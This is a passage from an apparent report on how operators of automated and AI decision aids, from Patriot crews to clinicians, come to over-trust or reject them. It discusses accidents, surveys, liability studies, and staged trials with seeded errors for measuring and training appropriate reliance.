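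Pooling 200 cases makes the same decline clear. Twenty doctors would normally disagree with the aid about 45 times, so 88 disagreements are far too many to be due to chance. This check doesn't require knowing the right diagnoses, but someone then has to find out whether the aid, the patients or the doctors have changed. It also works only if doctors form their own view before seeing the advice, which is another reason to have them record one.

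Some failures never produce a case that looks suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could notice the false alerts one at a time, but someone had to look at all the patients who developed sepsis to learn what share the model missed. Another American algorithm used past spending on patients as a stand-in for how ill they were, and so selected too few Black patients for extra care. Each score could look reasonable until researchers compared equally ill patients.

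Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to monitor aids across many patients and share responsibility for catching failures. Operators may still be the first to see an invented test result or a run of disagreements, so they need to know whom to tell and whether to keep using the aid during the investigation.

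## What accidents, service experience and surveys show

In the experiments described so far, nobody was hurt when an operator followed bad advice. Accidents show what trained people did when the consequences were real, and investigators often record what the training had covered. Two American air-defence systems are useful to compare because the Army and the Navy taught their crews to treat similar automation very differently.

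### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's ground-based Patriot missile battery and the Navy's shipboard Aegis weapons system both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards threats. Kahn and colleagues compare them because they offer nearly the same levels of automation. At the lowest level, the crew labels each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile. At a higher level, the software acts as a decision aid by picking out the threats, and the crew decides whether to fire. At the highest level, the software fires unless someone stops it.

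Army guidance from 2002 made the highest level of automation Patriot's default, since crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each track, and they can identify it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned sailors that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity by radio signal, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), might not be working properly. If an aircraft didn't reply, they were to send other aircraft to it.

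That instruction is good by the standards of the earlier sections, because it names a part that fails, a sign of the failure and a way to check. But the same passage told sailors to assume that the aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they had no correct reply. So when time was short, even a crew that had learned to doubt the equipment would treat the lack of a correct reply as evidence of a threat.

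### What Patriot crews had learned

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

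With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very rare errors mattered. If the software misclassified only one sortie in 20,500, it would produce two false targets alongside the nine real ones, so 18% of its targets would be friendly. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, and the same share were friendly. The software's error rate may have been higher, since this count leaves out any misclassified aircraft that crews chose not to shoot at.

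*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an investigation that the commander of the Army's air-defence centre had requested. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but this information never reached operator training or combat procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

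The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot crews' training as "rote drills". Evaluators graded crews on the same drills, so a crew could earn good marks and believe it was ready for combat without ever having questioned one of the system's classifications. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", much as a demonstration that showed only correct answers might.

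Hawley's account is weaker as evidence because the general who asked for the investigation had already complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", and the investigators found what he expected. The Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the training, which makes Hawley's account more credible, although the board also heard from Army officials.

Neither investigation can show that better training would have saved the two aircraft. Crews with the same training also engaged all nine ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. A crew taught to hesitate might have held fire on the Tornado but failed to stop a missile, and the accident reports cannot show how often either would have happened. The board noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

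### How fair the comparison is

The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

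Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation. But the crew may have misread the information rather than distrusted it, just as some students in Berlin opened the right readings but failed to take them in. A crew that distrusts a good system needs to learn how reliable it is, while a crew that misreads a display needs practice in saying what it shows while under pressure.

The 1991 manual is also weak evidence about this crew, because it dates from three years after the shootdown. The two services were also doing different jobs. A Patriot crew was two people in a van, and in the Tornado case they had less than ten seconds to decide. Some batteries had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. A ship's crew had more people to question an identification, but it was also fighting a battle at sea.

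Each service had too few disasters to show whose training was safer. Judging that would require data on how often crews received a wrong classification and what they did about it. The comparison does show that an organisation can decide how much its operators defer to an automated system, and that the Army decided this without passing on what its own tests had found.

### What training could not have fixed

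Ding (2024) blames Patriot's malfunction on poor contact between the Army's users and the contractors who developed its software, and rejects the idea that a better organisational culture could have prevented it. Ding accepts that human error also played a part. Ding's argument is a good objection to calling the incidents a training failure, since no course for operators would have corrected the software. But it leaves open whether a better-informed crew would have caught the error. In both Ding's account and Hawley's, what one group knew about the system did not reach the people who needed it.

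Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was a separate problem. The Defense Science Board found that it performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which the Army acknowledged the low identification rate and recommended running Patriot manually. Manual operation gives crews a chance to object, but they would identify aircraft from the same speeds, positions and IFF replies as the software. If those are misleading, a careful operator may make the same mistake. The board wanted the IFF repaired and safe corridors created for returning aircraft, which would give crews better evidence.

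Boeing had information about the 737 MAX that its pilots lacked. One of these airliners crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had a new function called MCAS, which lowered the nose automatically to help prevent a stall. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, so it was not a decision aid, but pilots could override it if they recognised what was happening. Before the first crash, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Indonesia's official investigation listed the missing guidance and training among the contributing factors.

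The US National Transportation Safety Board examined both crashes and an earlier flight whose crew had kept control. Kahn and colleagues report that it found the pilots' responses varied across the three flights and didn't match what Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard. Boeing's simulator tests hadn't reproduced the sensor fault, which set off several other alarms at once. Like the Army with Patriot, Boeing had relied on operators to make up for a fault in the automation without testing whether they could.

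After the first crash, Boeing and the American regulator told pilots how to respond. The second crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using, as instructed, but struggled to adjust the trim by hand, and the plane crashed. The written instructions had given them the procedure but no practice with the alarms and the heavy controls. Even well-trained pilots would still have been flying an aircraft in which one bad sensor could cause the nose to be pushed down.

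| Problem | What training might have changed | What needed another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's software mistook aircraft for missiles | Crews could have known about the fault and practised with examples | Correcting the software |
| Patriot's IFF often failed | Crews could have treated a missing reply as weak evidence | Repairing the IFF and setting up safe corridors |
| Patriot crews had seconds to decide, with little outside information | Crews could have recognised doubtful tracks faster | Better communications and more people |
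| The crew of the Vincennes misreported a climbing airliner | Sailors could have practised reading the display under stress | Possibly a clearer display |
| 737 MAX pilots did not know about MCAS | Pilots could have practised the failure in a simulator | A design that didn't depend on one sensor |

The middle column is the most speculative, because nobody can rerun these events with a better-trained crew.

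The Army did try to train Patriot crews better in 2005 and 2006, when it prepared a unit to test new software intended to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. The unit completed its training sessions, but individuals and crews didn't meet their performance goals, so counting completed sessions would have given a false impression that the unit was ready. During the test, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of operators than the current training standard provided.

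Hawley also found that the Army had long dismissed human errors in Patriot tests as isolated training issues to fix later, and then left most of them unfixed. A recommendation for more training can therefore do harm if it lets a developer leave a known fault in place. The Defense Science Board's classified report, quoted by Hawley, recommended more demanding training through simulations with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", which is similar to the failure exposure in the Berlin experiments.

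### Trained staff who trust AI more

Surveys cover many more people than accident reports, including the majority who have never had an accident. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire that 756 people completed between December 2024 and March 2025. Most were cardiologists, and about a quarter were nurses, technicians and related staff. Of the 731 who answered the question about formal training in AI, only 57 (7.8%) had any. Among those with training, 58% used AI at least once a week, compared with 21% of the others.

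Respondents also rated their trust in AI's diagnostic output, with scores above 60 out of 100 counted as high. The odds of high trust were 5.85 times as great among trained staff (95% CI 2.04 to 24.69), after adjusting for profession, research work, sex, age and whether they worked in a university hospital. If 60% of untrained staff reported high trust, for example, this odds ratio would put the figure for trained staff at about 90%, which is 1.5 times as high rather than almost six times. The confidence interval would run from about 75% to 97%. Only 57 respondents were trained, so an estimate of 90% would depend on about six people who did not report high trust.

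Bouali and colleagues suggest that education helps clinicians understand AI's limitations and calibrate their expectations. Some untrained respondents may indeed have been dismissing good tools, and a course could have shown them that the tools worked. But the survey measured how much people trusted AI, not whether the tools they used warranted that trust. A course that mostly showed AI succeeding could produce the same high trust and lead its graduates to accept more wrong advice.

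The courses may instead have had little effect. People who already like AI are more likely to take a course in it, and people who use AI every week have more reason to. Adjusting for research work and age removes some of this difference but cannot account for enthusiasm before the training, which the survey did not record. Participation was also voluntary, and the researchers recruited largely online, which probably attracted people comfortable with technology.

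These explanations could all be partly true, and a questionnaire given once cannot separate them. The planned follow-up after 12 months could show whether people's trust rises after they take a course, but not whether any extra trust is justified.

In the survey, the share of cardiologists with high confidence in AI for treatment decisions rose from 64% to 84% if the AI explained its reasoning. The researchers see this as a reason to build in explanations, but explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance in experiments, so some of the added confidence may be misplaced. Among people who never used AI, 22.6% saw no need for training, compared with 7.6% of regular users. A hospital that offers voluntary courses may therefore mostly train people who already use its tools.

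### Enthusiasm and healthy scepticism

Interviews can explain attitudes that a questionnaire only counts. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, last reviewed in 2023, draws on interviews about the use of AI in Britain's National Health Service. It recommends that clinicians balance enthusiasm for AI with healthy scepticism, and that training teach them to recognise automation bias and four other biases:

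- aversion bias, which is doubting AI despite strong evidence that it performs well
- alert fatigue, which is ignoring alerts after too many false ones
- confirmation bias, which is accepting advice uncritically because it matches one's own view
- rejection bias, which is dismissing advice without proper thought because it contradicts one's own view

The list is useful because it treats unjustified rejection as seriously as unjustified acceptance. It also covers cases where the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, which many experiments don't score. But a doctor can have a balanced attitude and still not know which recommendations to doubt.

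Interviewees expected attitudes to be hard to change, except after a clinical incident or poor performance by the AI. They also suggested having clinicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, then record whether the advice changed their minds. Health Education England warns that people who see the advice late may be more likely to reject it wrongly. The interviews recorded opinions about what would help and did not measure errors prevented.

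A large experiment gives some support to the worry that a little knowledge of AI can make people trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with somewhat more knowledge were prone to automation bias, but the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Kahn and colleagues warn that people who know nothing about a technology can fear and reject it, while those who know a little can become overconfident.

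If the same pattern held as one person learned more, a short introductory course could turn a sceptical beginner into an over-reliant user. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because Horowitz and Kahn controlled the advice participants received but not how much they knew about AI. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in education and work, and may be better at the task. The participants were members of the public with general knowledge of AI, whereas a trained operator should also know how their particular aid fails. The finding is a good reason to test people after a short course, but not to withhold the course.

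### When disagreeing costs more

Training may teach doctors to override an aid in certain cases, but they also have to consider what happens if the override is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on research that examined this with mock jurors. More than 1,300 people read about malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a problem on a scan, in one case a brain bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

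| What the mock jurors read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

Jurors judged the same mistake by a radiologist more harshly if the AI had been right. In one case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a lung cancer that the radiologist missed. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to find against radiologists who had disagreed with it.

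These results suggest that the law discourages doctors from dismissing alerts more than from disagreeing with the system in general. A radiologist who overrides an all-clear and orders another scan runs little risk of a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, much less than one who dismisses an alert. Some caution about dismissing alerts is right, because a missed bleed is much worse than a needless scan. In the earlier example, where a miss was nine times as bad as a needless follow-up, the doctor should order a follow-up if the chance of a problem was above 10%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem 19 times as bad, that threshold falls to 5%. The doctor will then order a follow-up for a patient with a 7% chance of a problem, even after learning that such alerts are usually false.

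The effect isn't limited to scans or to American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, had people judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. The 1,202 American participants gave these average ratings:

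| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, slightly more than the 0.29 gained by giving the standard dose. The study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They rated a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice at 5.31, compared with 6.03 for one who accepted it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI, but these ratings suggest that the law may stop doctors from overruling the AI.

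Reading a short scenario is very different from sitting through a trial, though, and neither study observed doctors at work. The researchers Bettelheim quotes fear that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, but they have not measured whether this happens. A doctor may also worry more or less about lawsuits than the risk warrants.

Radiologists could reduce their legal risk by reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, who again read about a radiologist who had dismissed a correct alert for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But in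 the heart-sound experiment, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice were no better at resisting wrong advice, so the extra reading may protect the radiologist legally more than it helps the patient. It also takes time that many radiologists don't have.

Legislation could also affect whether doctors follow or override AI. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect doctors from liability when AI injures patients despite being used as intended. It also wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure would help trainers, and it could help doctors in court, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rates. But the liability protection could discourage doctors from disagreeing with the AI. If it covered those who followed wrong advice but not those who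 wrongly overrode good advice, following the AI would carry even less legal risk.

A hospital can control how its managers review mistakes, though not how juries judge them. If managers investigate only the overrides that went wrong, doctors will learn to stop overriding the AI, whatever they learned in training. Reviewers should look just as closely at cases where accepting the AI's advice caused harm, and judge both kinds of decision by what the doctor could have known at the time.

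## Staged trials before and after an aid enters service

To review accepted and rejected advice fairly, a hospital has to know how often its aid is wrong, how often its doctors notice, and how often they reject good advice. It can learn this by introducing the aid in stages, and each stage can supply teaching material for the next.

### Five stages

Most proposals for testing medical aids start with past cases with known outcomes. The hospital then runs a silent trial, also called shadow mode. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this adds a test of whether the aid's inputs arrive reliably and on time, and whether it would raise more alerts than staff could handle.

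Past cases and a silent trial give an estimate of e, the aid's error rate in the checking rule. Operators don't see the aid's advice in either, so d, the share of errors they catch, and f, the share of good advice they reject, have to be measured in simulation or live use.

| Stage | Question answered | Data collected | What operators learn | Condition for moving on or back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
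| Past local cases | Does the aid work on our patients and equipment? | Errors by type of case | What its output looks like | Move on if errors stay within limits set beforehand; otherwise narrow the aid's use or reject it |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data? | Errors, delays, missing inputs, number of alerts, staff's own decisions | Where it fails locally | Move on if errors and alerts stay within limits; return to past cases if the model or its settings change |
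| Simulation with staged failures | Do operators catch errors and accept good advice? | d, f and requests for help | How to notice an error and what to do next | Move on if operators catch the dangerous errors without rejecting much good advice; otherwise teach and test again |
| Supervised use by a few people | Do they do the same with real patients? | Overrides and reasons, harm, time per case | How to use it under pressure | Expand if results hold for an agreed period; return to silent running if a stop rule applies |
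| Wider use with monitoring | Do the results last? | Error and override rates, audits, software changes | What has changed since training | Continue within limits; otherwise suspend the aid |

The hospital has to choose most of the limits in the last column. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers differ widely in what they call silent trials and how they report them, and that no formal guidance exists. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes a similar sequence for reproductive medicine and gives a firm rule for stopping, which is that the hospital should suspend the system when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside limits it set in advance.

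Not every aid needs all five stages. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* recommends choosing stages based on the possible consequences and how easily staff could reverse them. A tool that suggests appointment times needs much less testing than one that suggests drug doses.

### Running the aid silently

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

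A silent trial works well for testing predictions of how long patients will stay in hospital. Each prediction can be checked when the patient goes home, and clinicians who haven't seen it can't help it come true by planning around it.

Many aids can't be checked against such a clear answer. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a tool for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but that decision can also depend on the family's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. When the aid's output differs from such a record, the aid may still be right. Someone should review these cases before an instructor teaches them as the aid's mistakes.

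A silent trial can also raise an ethical problem, which *Transforming sepsis management* describes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial withholds the aid's warnings from the treating team, even when a warning could help a patient. But nobody knows whether the warnings are worth acting on until the trial is over. A reasonable compromise would be to have a clinician outside the treating team review the most urgent warnings and pass on any that seem right.

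British air-traffic researchers are following a similar order. NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace, is developing AI agents with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Karp and Iannotta, writing in Aerospace America, describe an early trial in which an agent directed recorded flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed recorded traffic above 30,000 feet.

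The controllers then commented on the agent's performance and pointed out mistakes in the simulation, such as an airspace sector with the wrong shape. The next trial, planned for 2026, gives an agent live data and compares its instructions with the controllers' own. Data can flow only one way, so the agent's instructions cannot reach a real aircraft. The researchers see a decision aid for controllers as a possible medium-term use. If they build one, some controllers will have seen how it behaves and helped to correct it before it can influence their work.

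### Turning local failures into lessons

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British National Health Service trial of an aid that finds abnormalities on chest X-rays. Staff reviewed the aid's hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose settings, validate the aid and prepare its safety documents. Instructors can also use such outputs in training.

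Suppose a hospital silently runs the imaginary lung-nodule aid from earlier on 1,000 scans. The developer had warned about an old scanner that this hospital doesn't own. The hospital finds that the aid was wrong on 15 of 60 scans of patients who couldn't hold their breath, and on only 20 of the other 940. It can replace the developer's warning with its own: "If breathing has blurred the image, read it yourself before you look at the aid's result. The aid was wrong on 15 of 60 such scans here."

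The true error rate on those scans is probably between about 16% and 37%, which is high enough to justify the advice. But an analyst who applies the standard 5% test to 20 groups of scans has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks unusual by luck, so the hospital should check the pattern on the next few months' scans before teaching it as fact.

A silent trial also produces disagreements between the doctors and the aid, which make good cases for discussion because the aid couldn't have influenced the doctors. An instructor can show the scan, ask everyone to write down an answer, and only then reveal the aid's output and what the patient turned out to have. The set should include cases where the aid was right and the doctor wrong, as well as cases where both were wrong. The hospital will find cases where both were wrong only by following patients up. Removing the original doctor's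 name will make people more willing to discuss the mistake.

Some failures that doctors could learn from may not appear without deliberate testing. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says researchers must test an aid on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal or anatomy unlike anything in its training data, before it leaves the silent stage. The results can show doctors what the aid does with a case it should never have received, and whether it gives any sign that something is wrong.

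### Rehearsing with a simulated patient

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice from an AI in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses that the researchers had written themselves.

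The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, stopping recommendations at those rates would reduce errors only if the aid was wrong more than about 26% of the time. But letting an unsafe dose through is worse, because an extreme dose could kill the patient, while a doctor who stops a safe dose can usually choose another safe one.

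Doctors either stopped an unsafe recommendation or referred it to a colleague in 92% of cases. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. A hospital that relies on this safeguard has to make sure juniors have someone to ask, including at night.

Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the monitor or chart to find out what was wrong. This may have been reasonable, since they had already examined the patient. Still, an instructor could ask trainees to name the reading that contradicts the advice. If the instructor reveals each error afterwards, the session also works as failure exposure.

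The 83% is probably higher than a hospital should expect on a busy ward. The doctors had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. Doctors who miss errors like these in a simulation aren't ready to use the aid with patients, and even those who catch them may miss a dose that is only moderately wrong.

### The first live users

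In medicine, a reporting guideline called DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an aid's output on real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that Vasey and colleagues developed it through a consensus process with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. The guideline focuses on whether the aid is clinically useful and safe, how people interact with it, and what a larger trial would need.

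*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers must state which patients and users the aid is for and how it fits into care. They should also consider reporting the number of users as well as patients, because 1,000 cases handled by three enthusiasts are little evidence of how a staff of 200 would use the aid.

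DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report but does not set a standard the aid must meet, so a study could satisfy every item and still show that the aid is dangerous. The hospital therefore needs its own rules for when to stop. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes switching on alerts for one bed or one unit at a time, with named recipients, a set response to each alert and rules for stopping.

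For training, the most useful record of a live case contains the doctor's first judgement, the aid's advice, the final decision, the reason for any override, and what happened to the patient. Without the outcome, the hospital would know how often doctors overrode the aid but not how often they should have. A supervisor can review the week's overrides with the doctors while they still remember the cases.

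A trial over the North Atlantic shows how an organisation outside medicine can limit early live use of an AI aid. Google's AI models forecast where aircraft will leave contrails that warm the climate, and air traffic controllers at NATS can direct flights to avoid those areas. About 20 to 40 test days are planned in each of two winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28 (ATI, *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*). Tests last seven to eight hours a day during quieter periods, and controllers can change a flight's altitude by up to 2,000 feet (Aerocorner, *The UK Just Launched the World’s First Airspace-Scale Contrail Avoidance Trial*).

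In quiet periods, controllers have time to question a forecast and a bad one can cause less trouble, so success then is weak evidence about busy periods. If NATS extended the system to heavier traffic, it would have to measure again how controllers used it.

### When the pilot goes well

A successful pilot also encourages people to trust the aid. Suppose five volunteers use an aid on 400 cases. The aid is wrong on 20 of them and the volunteers catch 16 of the errors, leaving uncorrected errors in 1% of cases. The hospital announces that 99% of cases were fine. Other doctors will reasonably credit the aid, although it was right only 95% of the time and the volunteers' checking raised the figure to 99%. If later users catch only eight in every 20 errors, 3% of cases will contain an uncorrected error, even though the aid is the same.

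Volunteers may check more than other staff because they know someone is reviewing their work. Or they may check less, because people who volunteer to try an AI often like AI. The hospital can't tell which from the pilot alone. It could reduce the problem by choosing units at random instead of asking for volunteers, and by measuring d and f again some months after the observers leave.

Each stage that an aid passes also removes a reason for users to be cautious. The intensive care doctors knew that their AI was untested on new patients, and most of them stopped its dangerous advice. After a good silent trial and a good pilot, an honest instructor has to tell new users that the aid did well in the hospital's tests. The physicians who failed to notice the heart-sound system's decline had heard something similar. New users' training should therefore include the errors from the pilot, who caught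 them, and how.

### Monitoring everyday use

An aid's failures to alert are easy to overlook once it is in wide use. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose that clinicians treat the lack of an alert as reassurance, and do so more as they come to trust the aid. When a patient then comes to harm, the incident report will record a doctor's oversight and may never mention the aid. They have not tested this hypothesis, but it fits the omission errors in earlier experiments. Auditors should therefore review a random sample of cases without alerts. Even if they find no missed problem in 200 such cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

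A fall in how often operators disagree with the aid may be another warning sign. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest tracking this for people who supervise AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, because a fall may mean that people are giving in more, not that the system is getting better. Override rates alone can't show which is happening, but the answers people give before seeing the advice can. If doctors' first answers differ from the advice as often as they did in January, but the doctors now keep those answers half as often, they have become more willing to give way. If their first answers differ less often, the aid, the patients or the doctors have changed.

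*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes using local audits to decide when doctors must check more carefully. If an audit finds that the aid does badly for a particular group of patients, the system can automatically prompt doctors to look more closely at those cases. The paper also recommends that hospitals track how often staff bypass these prompts, since staff start to ignore them when there are too many.

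### Planting errors in live work

Auditors can count only the errors that somebody finds. By planting seeded errors, an organisation can also estimate how many its operators miss.

Similarly, airport software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer reports the item, the system immediately reveals that it was fake, and the officer examines the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the data show how well officers searched, not how much they relied on an aid.

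An officer's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 planted images, as long as the images weren't too easy. Reliability was then 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues say reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. With only 20 images, reliability would be about 0.32. The scores did predict how well officers caught real prohibited items carried by undercover testers.

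A hospital's trial will usually include few planted errors. If it plants 20 in an aid's output and its doctors catch 14, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. That is enough to reject a claim that the doctors catch nearly every error, because doctors with a true catch rate of 90% would miss six or more of 20 only about 1% of the time.

Twenty planted errors are too few to show that a course worked. If the doctors caught 14 of 20 before the course and 17 of 20 after it, the improvement could easily be chance. The hospital would need about 120 planted errors before the course and 120 after it to detect a rise from 70% to 85% reliably. Twenty errors shared among ten doctors also can't show who needs help, since each doctor would see only two.

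The result can also help estimate how many real errors went unnoticed. If the doctors caught 28 real errors in the same period, and that was about 70% of the total, there were probably around 40, so they missed about 12. Using the ends of the interval, the total could be from about 33 to 58. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. The hospital also has to count how often the doctors rejected correct advice.

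How often a trial plants errors affects its result. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, but caught the same cancers when half did. If a hospital plants errors in 10% of cases and the aid is otherwise wrong in 1%, its doctors may look more vigilant during the test than they would be without it. The planted errors may also keep them vigilant, which is partly why airports use them, so vigilance could fall when the test stops.

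The greatest danger of planting errors in real cases is that a doctor follows one and harms a patient. The software would have to reveal the error before any order takes effect, and a fault in that safeguard could be fatal. Doctors may also dismiss a real error as another test, or start to reject sound advice. A safer method is to add finished cases to the doctor's list, as some airports add complete images of stored bags. This takes up working time, which is hard to justify in emergencies, but a mistake cannot affect anyone's treatment.

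Seeding is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but they warn that employers could use the data to judge performance instead. Some airports already reward or penalise officers based on their scores. Staff under that pressure may learn to recognise planted items rather than real ones, particularly since officers in an earlier study found about a third of such images unrealistic. A hospital should tell doctors that it plants errors, but not when. It should use small samples only to judge its training.

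### After an update

A change to an aid can make the trial results and the training out of date. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that laboratories should consider validating a system again after changes to its model, prompts, sources, interface or permissions. A hospital can't do this unless the developer tells it about the change, so the contract should require notice. It should also allow a return to the old version.

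The new version doesn't always have to repeat every stage. The hospital could run it silently while doctors keep using the old one, then compare the outputs. If the versions differ on 60 of 1,000 cases, reviewers can start with those 60 to see which errors have disappeared and which are new. They should still sample the cases where the versions agree, because both could be wrong.

The 60 cases can also be used to retrain experienced users. They don't need the whole course again, but they do need to see the cases where their old habits would now mislead them, including cases where the warnings they learned no longer apply. If the update introduces a dangerous new type of error, the hospital should repeat the simulation before it switches versions.

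### Keeping the skill to work without the aid

Doctors need to be able to work without an aid, both to recognise its mistakes and to continue when the hospital suspends it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors may lose some of this skill after they start using an aid. They studied experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at clinics that had introduced an aid for spotting polyps. In colonoscopies without the aid, the endoscopists' detection rate was significantly lower after they had started using it for other patients. A possible reason is that they had come to search less actively, since another study found that endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when such an aid was on.

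The study was observational, so another change over the same period could explain at least part of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the endoscopists were still using the aid on other patients, so the loss may be temporary.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an aid, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

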